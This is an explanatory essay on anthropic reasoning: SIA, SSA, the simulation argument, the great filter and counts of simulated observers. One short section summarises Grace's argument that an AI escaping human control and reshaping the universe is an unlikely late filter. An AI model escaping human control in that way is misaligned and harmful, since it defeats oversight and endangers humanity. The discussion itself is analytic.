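# Does the self-indication assumption strengthen the simulation argument?

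## Bostrom's simulation argument and the self-indication assumption, 2000 to 2003

Nick Bostrom introduced the simulation argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He argued that either nearly all civilizations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, or nearly all of those that could do so choose not to, or we almost certainly live in such a simulation ourselves. He did not say which of these alternatives is true.

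Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the fact that you exist is a reason to give more credence to possible worlds that contain more observers with your evidence. A world full of simulations would contain a great many people whose evidence looks like ours, so SIA seems to support the idea that we live in a simulation. But in 2010 Katja Grace also used SIA to argue that we will probably go extinct, and a civilization that dies out early runs no simulations.

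### The three alternatives and the formula

Bostrom has in mind civilizations that reach technological maturity, the stage at which they have built the powerful technologies that physics allows. Such a civilization could run ancestor simulations: computer models of its own history, or variations on it, detailed enough that the people inside have conscious experiences. The simulators would not need to model every atom, only enough to make the world look real from within. Bostrom argues that at least one of these is true:

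1. Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The third is the simulation hypothesis. The simulation argument is the claim that at least one of the three is true, so a person can accept the argument and still think the simulation hypothesis is false.

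The reasoning rests on a head count. Suppose C civilizations reach our stage, and H people live in each of them before maturity. Let f_P be the fraction of these civilizations that survive to maturity, f_I the fraction of mature civilizations that take an interest in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that an interested civilization runs, each covering its whole earlier history. Then there are C × H unsimulated people and C × f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. Divide the simulated people by the total, cancel C and H, and the fraction of simulated observers is

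f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

Suppose, pessimistically, that one civilization in a hundred survives (f_P = 0.01), one survivor in a hundred wants to simulate anyone (f_I = 0.01), and each that does runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000). The product is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. For f_sim to fall below 1% with the same N, f_P times f_I would have to be roughly one in a hundred million. The first two alternatives are worded "almost no" because moderately pessimistic values still leave f_sim close to 1.

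A million is also a low figure for N. Bostrom estimates that a mature civilization with the resources of one planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power.

Bostrom and Kulczycki reported a flaw in the formula in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011). H cancels only if civilizations that simulate and civilizations that don't have similar numbers of people before maturity. For example, if there are only two civilizations, one might die out after 100 billion people have lived in it, while the other matures after 1,000 and simulates its past once. The formula then gives f_sim = 1/3, but the true share of people who are simulated is about one in a hundred million.

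Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that a limit of one million is enough. If simulating civilizations typically had 100 billion people before maturity, the others would need more than 100 million billion each to break the argument, which would take some 100 million years at a steady population of 20 billion. The second repair counts only people at our position in history, ranking everyone by how close their birth falls to the first one-megahertz processor. A history contains at most one person with rank one billion, however long it lasts, so a populous civilization that never simulates anyone cannot dominate the count.

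### From a fraction to a credence

Even a correct head count says nothing yet about you. Bostrom gets from one to the other with a principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information that bears on which kind you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x:

Cr(simulated | f_sim = x) = x

The idea is older than the 2003 paper. Bostrom's doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), describes a world that consists of a prison with a hundred cells and one person in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see their own cell's colour. Bostrom says each prisoner should assign a 90% probability to being in a blue cell.

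One defence of a 90% credence in blue is that if all the prisoners bet on blue, ninety win. Bostrom recognises that this is not enough, since a list telling each prisoner by name which colour to bet on could make all hundred win. However, the prisoners can't tell the right list from the wrong ones. His better defence is that if they all hold the same credence, 90% is the only value at which no outsider can offer them bets that guarantee the group a loss. The case also doesn't need a lottery that assigned people to cells. Not knowing their cell's colour would justify the same credence even if they had been there since the beginning of the universe.

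Bostrom applies the same reasoning to a common objection, that we might be an early generation whose simulated successors do not exist yet. He grants the possibility in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), but replies that if simulated people vastly outnumber unsimulated ones and everybody guesses "early generation", almost everybody guesses wrong.

The proviso about having no relevant information is easier to attack. In *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism* (2012), Birch objects that the argument requires us to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computation while doubting our evidence about our own physical make-up. Bostrom answers objections of this kind by considering both possibilities. If we live in a simulation, the simulation hypothesis is true and the underlying reality permits simulations. If we don't, our evidence about computers is sound and the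 original argument applies. This reply defends the claim that one of the three alternatives holds. It helps less with estimating the values in the formula, because if we are simulated, f_P and N describe a world we have never seen.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

In the prison, everyone agrees on how many people exist. The dispute over SIA begins with hypotheses that differ on exactly that.

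Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates one person, in room 1. On tails he creates ten, in rooms 1 to 10. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this but not your room number. How likely is tails?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the actual observers in a chosen group, called your reference class. SSA does not favor worlds simply for having more observers. If the reference class is everyone God creates, you were certain to find yourself in a room either way, so the probability of tails stays at 1/2. Under SIA, you multiply each world's prior probability by the number of observers in it who have your evidence, which is one for heads and ten for tails, so the probability of tails rises to 10/11. You then open the door and see that you are in room 1.

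| What you know | Probability of tails under SIA | Probability of tails under SSA |
|---|---|---|
| You are in some room | 10/11 | 1/2 |
| You are in room 1 | 1/2 | 1/11 |

Under SSA, the room number is evidence for heads, since only one in ten people would see that number if the coin had landed tails. Under SIA, the same evidence only cancels the earlier boost to tails.

Joe Carlsmith's *Learning from the fact that you exist* (2021) distinguishes SIA from SSA by how each updates a world's prior probability. Let n be the number of people in a world who are in your epistemic situation, and r the number in your reference class. A user of SIA multiplies the prior by n, and a user of SSA multiplies it by n/r. Bostrom first defined SIA as an extra assumption to add to SSA, favouring worlds with many observers of any kind. Writers now use "SIA" for the two together, as GreaterWrong's wiki entry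 *Self-Indication Assumption* points out. The combination also multiplies the prior by n, because the r in the extra assumption cancels the r in SSA.

SIA became prominent as a reply to the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter originated and John Leslie developed. You are roughly the 70 billionth human. Suppose the total number of humans who ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Under SSA, your birth rank is a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct, so a 5% credence in that total should rise to about 98%. SIA multiplies the odds of the larger total by the same factor of a thousand, which returns the credence to 5%.

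The physicist Ken Olum thought this was the right answer. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he compares two ways of running an experiment that uses ten subjects if a coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Being picked is strong evidence for tails if the experimenter chooses subjects at random from a large pool, but it is no evidence if she decided in advance to include you. Olum argues that coming into existence is like being picked at random. Otherwise, you would have to suppose that God was determined to create you however the coin landed, and if it landed tails, most of the thousand people would be wrong to suppose this about themselves.

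Olum also raises the problem of the reference class. Suppose a coin toss creates ten humans if it lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. You are human. On SSA, the probability of heads is 99% if chimpanzees belong to your reference class and 50% if they don't, so your answer depends on your view of chimpanzees' minds even though you know you aren't a chimpanzee. On SIA, the probability is 50% in both cases.

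### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's 2000 thesis already contained his counterexample to SIA. In it, the year is 2100 and physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The theoretical considerations are about evenly balanced, and a simple experiment will decide between the theories. A philosopher tells the physicists that they don't need the experiment, because our existence makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely to be true. SIA implies that the philosopher is right, which Bostrom takes as a strong reason to reject it.

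Bostrom also has a more direct reason for rejecting the self-indication assumption. He argues in the thesis that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, because only actual observers ever think of themselves as samples. Your existence is therefore evidence against theories on which there would probably be no observers, but it does not help decide between theories with many observers and theories with few. This contradicts Olum's view that you are a random draw from a pool of possible people.

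Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, but suggested that perhaps they should not. Suppose a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. You refuse, and you still refuse when the promised sum is ten million, so your trust in the stranger must shrink at least as fast as the promise grows. Perhaps the initial probability of a theory should likewise shrink at least as fast as the universe it describes grows.

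Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003), found no basis for penalizing theories that posit a larger universe. They replied that scientists who value simplicity want few independent assumptions but don't object to large amounts of matter, and that cosmologists readily posit an enormous universe. They then changed the thought experiment so that a penalty on size would make no difference. Two new theories agree on the size of the cosmos, but one of them packs observers a trillion times more densely. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded theory, and loses when an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of error favors the sparse one. Because the crowded theory has a trillion times more observers, he still gives the sparse theory only about one chance in a million, and bets again.

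Olum could extend the penalty from size to the number of observers, but that would exactly cancel SIA and, with it, the answer to the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković conclude that "SIA is a blind alley." In a separate paper, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković had similarly found no compelling reason to accept the assumption.

The lost bet in the presumptuous philosopher story is a little unfair, since Bostrom and Ćirković chose the outcome, and such outcomes would be very rare if SIA were correct. The philosopher's stubbornness after a good experiment is harder to dismiss. Still, the case rests on conflicting intuitions and doesn't show a contradiction in SIA. Bostrom and Ćirković concede that SSA has results about as strange when applied to all observers without restriction. They avoid these results by letting the reference class change with a person's situation, which leaves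 the doomsday argument inconclusive without help from SIA. Carlsmith has since defended SIA against the presumptuous philosopher objection.

### Why the simulation argument does not need SIA

The simulation argument and the attack on SIA appeared in consecutive issues of the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Bostrom's positions were consistent, because SIA and SSA give different answers to only some questions.

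SIA and SSA agree in one of Carlsmith's cases. God flips a fair coin and creates ten people either way. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue; on tails, all ten get red. You see that yours is red. Under SIA, you compare the number of people with red jackets on heads and tails (one and ten), while under SSA you compare the proportion (one tenth and all). Both methods give heads a probability of 1/11.

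Agreement comes more easily still when the world is fixed and the only open question is who you are in it. Take a world with prior probability P that contains s simulated and u unsimulated people with your evidence. Under SIA the world has weight P(s + u), of which Ps belongs to the simulated people. Under SSA both quantities are divided by r. Either way, the probability that you are simulated, given that this is the actual world, is

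s / (s + u)

If there are a hundred simulated people for every unsimulated one, the probability of being simulated is 100/101 under both SSA and SIA. For SSA, this requires placing simulated and unsimulated people in one reference class, as Bostrom does. Given that, the step from "most people like us are simulated" to "we probably are" uses the same reasoning as the prison example, with 100 blue cells and one red, and anyone has to accept it whether they think SIA is absurd or obviously right.

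Your overall credence in the simulation hypothesis also depends on how likely you think each kind of world is. The two rules can disagree about this, because worlds where civilizations die out before maturing, worlds where they mature but simulate nobody, and worlds with many simulations may contain different numbers of people like us. Bostrom left these probabilities open. In the FAQ he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability", declines to name a figure, and says that we lack very strong evidence for or against any of the three alternatives. If we found hazards that destroy practically every advanced civilization, the first alternative, extinction before maturity, would become more likely and the other two less likely.

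SIA would also shift our credences in the argument's three alternatives, even without new discoveries about hazards or what mature civilizations want. But we can't determine the direction of the shift from f_sim, because it is a ratio in which C and H cancel. A world with a hundred simulated people and one unsimulated person has the same f_sim as a world with a hundred trillion simulated people and one trillion unsimulated people. If all of them share our evidence, SIA gives the second world a trillion times the weight of the first.

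## Katja Grace's argument that extinction lies ahead, 2010

Whether SIA makes early extinction more or less likely depends on which worlds contain the most people like us. In 2010 Katja Grace applied SIA to the puzzle of why space looks empty. She argued that the worlds with the most people like us are those where civilizations at our stage are common but nearly all of them fail.

### The great filter

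Astronomers can see more than 10^20 stars that are billions of years old, and none of them seems to have produced a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Something must make this extremely unlikely for any given star. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) named this obstacle in *The Great Filter* and asked how much of it we have already passed. Life might hardly ever begin, or hardly ever become intelligent, or technological civilizations might nearly always die out before they leave their home planet.

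Where the filter lies matters because we have already passed the early obstacles. If the origin of life is the hard step, we have been lucky, and the empty sky is no reason to worry about our future. If the filter lies ahead of us, whatever stopped the others will probably stop us too. Finding that life had begun independently on Mars would therefore be bad news, because it would make one of the early obstacles look easy.

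Even a small part of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead. Hanson's *Beware future filters* (2010) puts the whole filter at at least twenty factors of ten, to match the number of stars. If a tenth of those factors still lie ahead, our chance of ever starting a visible wave of colonization is below 1%.

### Three possible worlds

In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) imagines three worlds with three planets each. A planet can pass through three stages. Ours is in the second, a technological civilization still confined to its planet. In each world, one planet reaches the last stage and the filter stops the other two. The worlds differ only in where the filter stops those two planets. In *Very Bad News* (2010), Hanson describes the filter's three positions as before life, before intelligence and before space colonization.

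| Position of the filter | Planets that reach stage 1 | Planets that reach stage 2 (ours) | Planets that reach stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Before space colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Suppose the three worlds start out equally likely, and each planet has the same population at every stage it reaches. Grace first multiplies each world's probability by its total population, which gives odds of 3:5:7. She then accounts for our being at stage 2. People at that stage make up 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 of the three populations, so the odds become 1:1:3. The probability of a late filter therefore rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

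Grace points out that three planets are far too few. With a billion planets, one of which gets through, the odds would be 1:1:1,000,000,000, and a late filter would be practically certain.

This is surprising because SIA is the standard way to escape the doomsday argument. Grace discusses why it doesn't help here in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. In the doomsday argument, a short human history and a long one each contain exactly one person with your birth rank, but the worlds Grace compares contain different numbers of people at our stage. Hanson had relied on SIA to reject the doomsday argument, and after seeing Grace's version he wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of the risk to humanity. Later that year he still thought nearly all of the filter was probably behind us, perhaps at the origin of life, but he wasn't willing to bet our future on it.

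Grace's argument appears to support the first alternative in Bostrom's simulation argument, that almost no civilizations at our stage survive to technological maturity. But a late filter supports this alternative only to the extent that civilizations fail to spread because they die out. The sky would also look empty if civilizations matured and chose not to spread, and those civilizations could still run ancestor simulations.

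### The calculation with a continuous range

The same reasoning works without a fixed list of worlds. Let p_c be the chance that a star produces a civilization like ours, and p_e the chance that such a civilization goes on to expand through space. Suppose the empty sky tells us that

p_c × p_e = 10^-10

This leaves open how much of the difficulty comes before our stage and how much after it. Suppose your credence in p_c is log-uniform between 10^-10 and 1, so that each factor of ten in that range gets 10%. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, gives a reason to start from a distribution like this. The rate at which civilizations appear depends on many factors, and even modest uncertainty about each makes their product uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

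The number of civilizations at our stage is proportional to p_c, so SIA multiplies the weight of each value of p_c by p_c. A log-uniform distribution has a density proportional to 1/p_c. These factors cancel, leaving a constant density between 10^-10 and 1, so the credence in any interval is its length. The top factor of ten, from 0.1 to 1, gets a credence of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

| p_c | p_e | Credence before SIA | Credence after SIA |
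|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10^-10 to 10^-9 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 10% | 0.9% |
| Below 0.001 | Above 10^-7 | 70% | 0.1% |

Before SIA, the average value of p_e is about 4%. Afterwards it is about two in a billion.

Fixing the product is a simplification. If p_c were close to 1, there would be civilizations around the nearest stars, and we might expect to have noticed some of them. SIA favors a higher p_c only up to the point where our failure to notice any neighbors becomes too improbable.

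Being fairly confident that we will survive doesn't block the argument. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that p_e is 1%, and give the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that it is one in a billion. The corresponding values of p_c are 10^-8 and 0.1, so SIA favors the pessimistic possibility by a factor of ten million. The odds are then about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the possibility you had almost dismissed. Anyone who finds the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning absurd will object to this argument for the same reason.

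### Priors and the passage of time

Stuart Armstrong's *SIA won't doom you* (2010) questions whether the three worlds are a fair sample. He considers four equally likely worlds, two with an early filter and two with a late one. In each pair, one world has twice as many civilizations at our stage as the other. SIA favors the more populous world in each pair, but the probability of a late filter stays at 1/2. Grace replied in the comments that he had made up for the early filter by making the world larger. For a world of any given size, a late filter still means more civilizations like ours.

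Grace compared it to drawing balls from one of two urns, one with only odd numbers and one with a mix of odd and even. Drawing number 17 is evidence for the odd urn. You could cancel that evidence by assuming that more balls came out of the mixed urn, but similar assumptions would cancel almost any evidence.

Armstrong's other objection was that the example ignores time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so the relevant civilizations are those at our stage at about the present date. Perhaps life everywhere needs billions of years to develop, and the galaxy is now full of civilizations that have just reached our level and will all survive. SIA favors that world too. Armstrong thought that world very improbable before applying SIA, and he still expected a full analysis to show that SIA makes doom slightly more likely.

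Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, later built a model that includes time, and found a large effect. In their model some civilizations expand in all directions at a speed v, a fraction of the speed of light, and no new civilization can arise in the space they have taken over. Let γ set the rate at which civilizations at our stage appear in unoccupied space, and let q be the fraction of them that go on to expand. The number that appear today, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, in a region nobody has taken over is proportional to

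γ × e^(−γ q v³ s)

The exponential is the fraction of space that is still unoccupied, and s is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Olson and Ord use a log-uniform prior for γ, which is proportional to 1/γ and cancels the γ in front. Adding up the exponential over all values of γ then gives 1/(q v³ s). SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each value of v by v³:

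P(q) → P(q)/q and P(v) → P(v)/v³

Both results then need rescaling so that they add up to 1. If you started out thinking it equally likely that half of all civilizations expand or that one in a thousand do, you should now be about 99.8% confident that one in a thousand do. When few civilizations expand, many more like ours can appear before the universe fills up.

The model also addresses the worry that civilizations might survive but stay at home. Olson and Ord split q into the chance of surviving until the technology is available and the chance of expanding after that. If the two are independent, SIA divides the prior for each chance by the value of that chance, so we should become more pessimistic about both survival and expansion. The same holds for any independent danger that every civilization at our stage must face.

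Olson and Ord suggest that the effect on v could be used to test SIA. Under SIA, someone who thinks the maximum practical speed is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 times the speed of light should become 99.9% confident in the lower speed. They therefore expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send probes to the stars at a fifth of the speed of light, to run into difficulties. They say that if much faster craft turn out to be practical, the prediction about our survival will lose credibility too.

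The test may be weak. Olson and Ord calculate that a perfect survey of the sky that found no expanding civilizations would cancel the whole shift in v but none of the shift in q. They don't estimate how close existing observations come to such a survey. If astronomers would already have noticed most expanding civilizations, fast spacecraft should not surprise a believer in SIA, and we would learn little about extinction from building them. In the model, q returns to its original estimate only once humanity begins expanding, when we no longer need the estimate.

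### Rival rules and the uniqueness of Earth

In her undergraduate honors thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace asked whether the conclusion depends on SIA. She compared SIA with SSA and with full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), which weights each world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences, including your memories. The statistician Radford Neal had proposed FNC in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Grace found that SIA and FNC reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depends on some of the assumptions.

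Grace explains in her summary of the thesis, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, that one of those assumptions is the reference class. If the class includes everyone at all three stages, SSA weights each of the three worlds by the fraction of its people who are at our stage (1/3, 1/5 and 3/7), and the probability of a late filter rises from 33% to about 45%. If the class includes only people at our stage, that fraction is 1 in every world and the probability doesn't change. Grace concluded that even people who can't choose between the three rules should think extinction more likely than they did before, provided they are confident that one of the rules is correct.

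FNC also helps to answer an objection in a LessWrong post now titled *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?*. The post points out that we know much more than what stage we are at: we also know our planet's mass, its distance from the sun, and which creatures evolved on it. No other planet in the observable universe is likely to match all of this, so however many alien civilizations there are, only one contains people with our exact evidence. SIA would then give no reason to favor a late filter.

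The author withdrew the objection after a discussion in the comments. It had compared "the filter is early and you exist on Earth" with "the filter is late and you exist on Earth", but your existence on Earth is supposed to be the evidence, and both hypotheses already include it. Suppose instead that there are four planets, that life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late, and that you will exist if there is life on Earth. Your existence then has a probability of 1/4 if the filter is early and 1 if it is late. If the two hypotheses began as equally likely, the late filter now has a probability of 80%. The other civilizations matter because a world where civilizations arise easily is more likely to have produced yours, so they don't need to contain copies of you.

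### Why the late filter is probably not AI

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argued that artificial intelligence that escapes human control is a poor candidate for a late filter. An AI that reshaped the reachable universe would be a visible expansion from our star, which is what the filter prevents. If we are about to build one, the whole filter is behind us and we are probably the only civilization in our position for a very long way. SIA disfavors that possibility for the same reason it disfavors a future of peaceful colonization. The argument doesn't cover every dangerous AI. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a later post about unfriendly AI, noted that an AI whose goals didn't require resources from beyond its own solar system would leave nothing for us to see.

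### The people the argument leaves out

Grace's example and Olson and Ord's model both count only people who live on physical planets. In each of Grace's worlds, one planet reaches stage 3, and it adds to the number of people like us only through those who lived on it earlier, at stage 2. This way of counting assumes that no one with our evidence is simulated. But a civilization that expands through space could also simulate people at our stage, who would have the same evidence as we do.

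## Shulman and Xu count the simulated observers, 2012 to 2022

Simulated people could reverse Grace's conclusion. If we count them, a universe where some civilizations survive may contain far more people with our evidence than one where all of them die out, and SIA would then favor the universe with survivors.

### The empty sky in a simulated world

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) reached this point in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* while examining some writers' argument that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. But evolution may have needed enormous luck. Every evolved civilization finds that intelligence arose on its planet, even if this happens on only one living planet in 10^1000, so our own case seems to provide little evidence about the odds.

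Accepting SIA is almost enough by itself to conclude that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution implies vastly more people like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything else we knew made the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis a trillion trillion times more probable than easy evolution, a believer in SIA should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

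They then turn to the late filter. Grace's argument that SIA favors it assumes that the sky is as empty as it looks. If we are simulated, the stars we see are part of the simulation and may be poor evidence of how many civilizations the underlying universe contains. SIA also makes it much more likely that we are simulated. Without SIA, you can accept the simulation argument and still doubt that simulations of people will ever exist, perhaps because you doubt that a simulated brain would be conscious. But SIA can raise even a small credence that they will exist to near certainty, because the worlds where they exist contain so many more people like you. It can do the same to a small credence that the simulators' computers are unimaginably large.

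### A trillion to one

In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (2021), Mark Xu developed the argument from interviews with Shulman. Xu takes Bostrom's first two alternatives, extinction before maturity and survival without simulations, to mean that nobody with our evidence is simulated. SIA makes both much less probable, because simulated people could vastly outnumber unsimulated people.

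Xu compares two scenarios. In one, young civilizations are common but all go extinct. In the other, a civilization spreads across many galaxies and simulates people in our situation. Xu supposes that each galaxy would contain a trillion times as many such people in the second scenario as in the first. SIA then multiplies the odds of simulation against extinction by a trillion, so someone who initially thought the simulation scenario a million times less likely than extinction would end up thinking it a million times more likely.

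The trillion-to-one penalty is for extinction. The second alternative, in which mature civilizations simulate nobody, usually does no better, because civilizations that expand still take over planets where others like us might have arisen. Such a world has few people like us, simulated or not. If mature civilizations also stay at home, however, there is room for as many civilizations at our stage as with a late filter, so the penalty would be about the same.

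Xu finds it inconsistent to accept Grace's argument but refuse to count simulated observers because simulations are too speculative. Anyone who accepts Grace's argument already lets a count of observers override ordinary evidence about our chances of surviving and traveling through space, which is how the presumptuous philosopher reasons.

Shulman and Xu argue only about what SIA implies, and neither endorses it. They prefer something closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which asks what to do rather than how likely you are to be a particular observer. Xu adds that Neal's rule, full non-indexical conditioning, gives similar results in finite worlds without duplicate observers, but undermines itself. The rule uses the probability that somebody in a world has exactly your experiences. Once that probability is close to 1, further copies of you barely raise it, yet the rule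 strongly favors worlds where there would be many copies.

### How many civilizations have to survive

Xu argues that under SIA, the simulation argument requires only enough expanding civilizations to claim nearly all the resources that could run simulations, even if most civilizations don't survive. Colonization is fast compared with the time a civilization takes to develop, so about one expanding civilization per reachable region is enough.

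Suppose expanding civilizations arise at random, with an average of λ in each region. The chance that a region has at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

The share of occupied regions is about 1% when λ is 0.01, 63% when λ is 1 and 99.995% when λ is 10. SIA favors higher values of λ until most regions are occupied, after which raising λ adds hardly any simulated people.

A region ends up divided among ten expanding civilizations if ten arise and all of them expand, or if ten million arise and one in a million expands. If the expanding civilizations devote the same share of their resources to simulating people like us in both cases, the number of simulated people is about the same. The unsimulated people are too few to matter much in either case. SIA therefore barely shifts the odds between a world where survival is certain and one where it is a million-to-one chance, so Xu concludes that SIA does not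 strongly support any particular view about late filters in the unsimulated universe.

SIA therefore doesn't penalize every world that Bostrom's first alternative allows. It penalizes worlds with few or no simulations, but some worlds where most civilizations fail still contain many simulations. In the region with ten million civilizations, for example, almost none survive to maturity, yet nearly everyone with our evidence is simulated, so the first and third alternatives are both true.

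### A worked example

Once SIA has reweighted the possible worlds, Shulman and Bostrom divide each world's probability evenly among the observers in it who have your evidence.

As a simple example, let a "history" be the life of one civilization up to our stage. Suppose that every history, simulated or not, contains the same number of people with our evidence, and that there are three possible worlds.

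| World | Prior | Unsimulated histories | Simulated histories | Weight under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction first | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Survival without simulations | 45% | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Survival with simulations | 10% | 1 | 1,000 | 100.1 |

Without SIA, each world's probability stays at its prior. SSA gives the same result if your reference class contains only people with your evidence. You can be simulated only in the last world, where 1,000 of 1,001 histories are simulated, so your credence in being simulated is 0.10 × 1,000/1,001, or about 10%. Under SIA, the weights total 101, of which simulated people account for 0.10 × 1,000 = 100, so your credence in being simulated is 100/101, or about 99%.

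The table underweights extinction because it includes only one civilization at our stage, whereas Grace argued that there can be many if the filter is late. If the extinction world has 100 unsimulated histories, its weight rises to 45, the total rises to 145.55, and your credence in being simulated falls to 100/145.55, or about 69%. Nearly all the remaining credence goes to extinction.

More generally, if the extinction world has k unsimulated histories and the simulation world has N simulated ones, SIA gives

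Cr(simulated) = 0.10N / (0.45k + 0.45 + 0.10(N + 1))

| Unsimulated histories in the extinction world (k) | Simulated histories in the simulation world (N) | Simulated, without SIA | Simulated, with SIA | Extinction first, with SIA, if we are unsimulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 99% | 45% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 99.95% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.2% | Above 99.99% |

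### Total numbers and shares

If k rises from 1 to 100,000 while N stays at 1,000, simulated people still make up 99.9% of those with our evidence in the simulation world, but your credence in being one of them falls from 99% to 0.2%. SIA weights each world by the total number of people in it with our evidence, not by the share of them who are simulated. It therefore favors the simulation hypothesis only if simulations supply more people like us than any rival world does, after adjusting for each world's prior probability. In slides on anthropic reasoning, Shulman contrasts the relative frequency of your experiences with their absolute number, and describes SSA as a rule about proportions.

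Whether simulations would contain enough people depends on computing power and on what the simulators want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), Tristan Cook cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could simulate 10^29 human lives per second. Cook allows for up to 10^12 people living before a civilization begins to expand. Simulating that many lives would take 10^-17 of the supercluster's resources for one second.

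There could be many civilizations if the filter is late, but simulations could still contain far more people. Suppose a civilization of 10^12 people had arisen around every one of 10^20 stars, as many as there are in hundreds of millions of galaxies like the Milky Way. That is 10^32 people, and on Bostrom's estimate a single supercluster could simulate as many in 1,000 seconds. So if the estimate is even roughly right, and some civilizations want to simulate people at our stage in large numbers, the rows of the table that favor extinction are not realistic. The assumption about what civilizations want is weaker than the estimate, because a civilization with that much computing power might use none of it to simulate people like us.

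### If we are not simulated

Raising N from a thousand to a million has no visible effect on the last column of the table. As before, SIA gives a world with prior P, s simulated people and u unsimulated people the weight P(s + u). If you assume that you are unsimulated, you discard the part that belongs to simulated people, which leaves

P(s + u) × u/(s + u) = Pu

The number of simulations no longer affects the result. Anyone who assumes that we are unsimulated returns to Grace's calculation, and should expect a late filter for the reasons she gave.

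One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post made this point by separating four questions.

| Question | Answer under SIA |
|---|---|
| Are we simulated? | Almost certainly |
| If we are simulated, do civilizations in the unsimulated universe face a large late filter? | Not necessarily |
| If we are unsimulated, does our world have a large late filter? | Yes |
| If we are simulated, will something stop our simulated civilization from spreading? | Almost certainly |

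A detailed simulation of a civilization that spreads to the stars takes far more computing than a simulation of its early history, so simulators would probably run many more of the short ones. We would then almost certainly live in a short one and never reach the simulated stars, perhaps because the simulators switch it off first. Another commenter gave a different reason to expect a bad end. Civilizations that want to know how likely they are to meet others might run many simulations of a civilization's most dangerous period to see how often it ends in disaster.

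On this view, the simulation hypothesis gives Grace's conclusion another way to come true rather than undercutting it. The commenter who posed the four questions preferred this wording, but conceded that the difference was mostly verbal. It does matter for Bostrom's alternatives, though. The first alternative is about whether unsimulated civilizations usually survive to maturity, and someone switching off our simulation wouldn't be evidence either way.

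### Which question matters for action

The same commenter thought that the filter facing unsimulated civilizations hardly matters to us if we are simulated, since it isn't a fact about our own world. One person replied that their first reaction was to disagree. Another argued that our future if we are unsimulated matters more than the probability of being unsimulated suggests. On this argument, people who care mainly about the long-run future of the universe, and whose choices affect it far more if they are unsimulated, should act as though being unsimulated were more likely than they think it is.

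If your choices matter a thousand times more when you are unsimulated, you can weight each possibility by multiplying its probability by its importance. Being unsimulated then has about 99.8% of the total weight in the table's case where your credence in being simulated is 69%, and still has about 31% in the case with a million simulations.

But not every unsimulated civilization faces such high stakes. If ours is bound to die out soon, we can do little about the distant future. Someone who cares mostly about that future should therefore plan for the worlds where survival is possible, even while thinking that extinction is 99% likely if we are unsimulated.

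Cook turns this idea into a formula. Let n be the number of civilizations like ours that arise, q the fraction of civilizations that go on to expand, and V the volume of space that an expanding civilization starting now would end up controlling. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible in total, and who counts the choices of all their exact copies together, should multiply the prior of each world by

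q × n × V

If expanding civilizations simulate their own pasts in proportion to their resources, SIA gives worlds the same weights as concern for the total good does. So a person who leaves simulations out but cares about the total good done should bet on the same worlds as a believer in SIA who counts simulations.

### Simulations in a model of expanding civilizations

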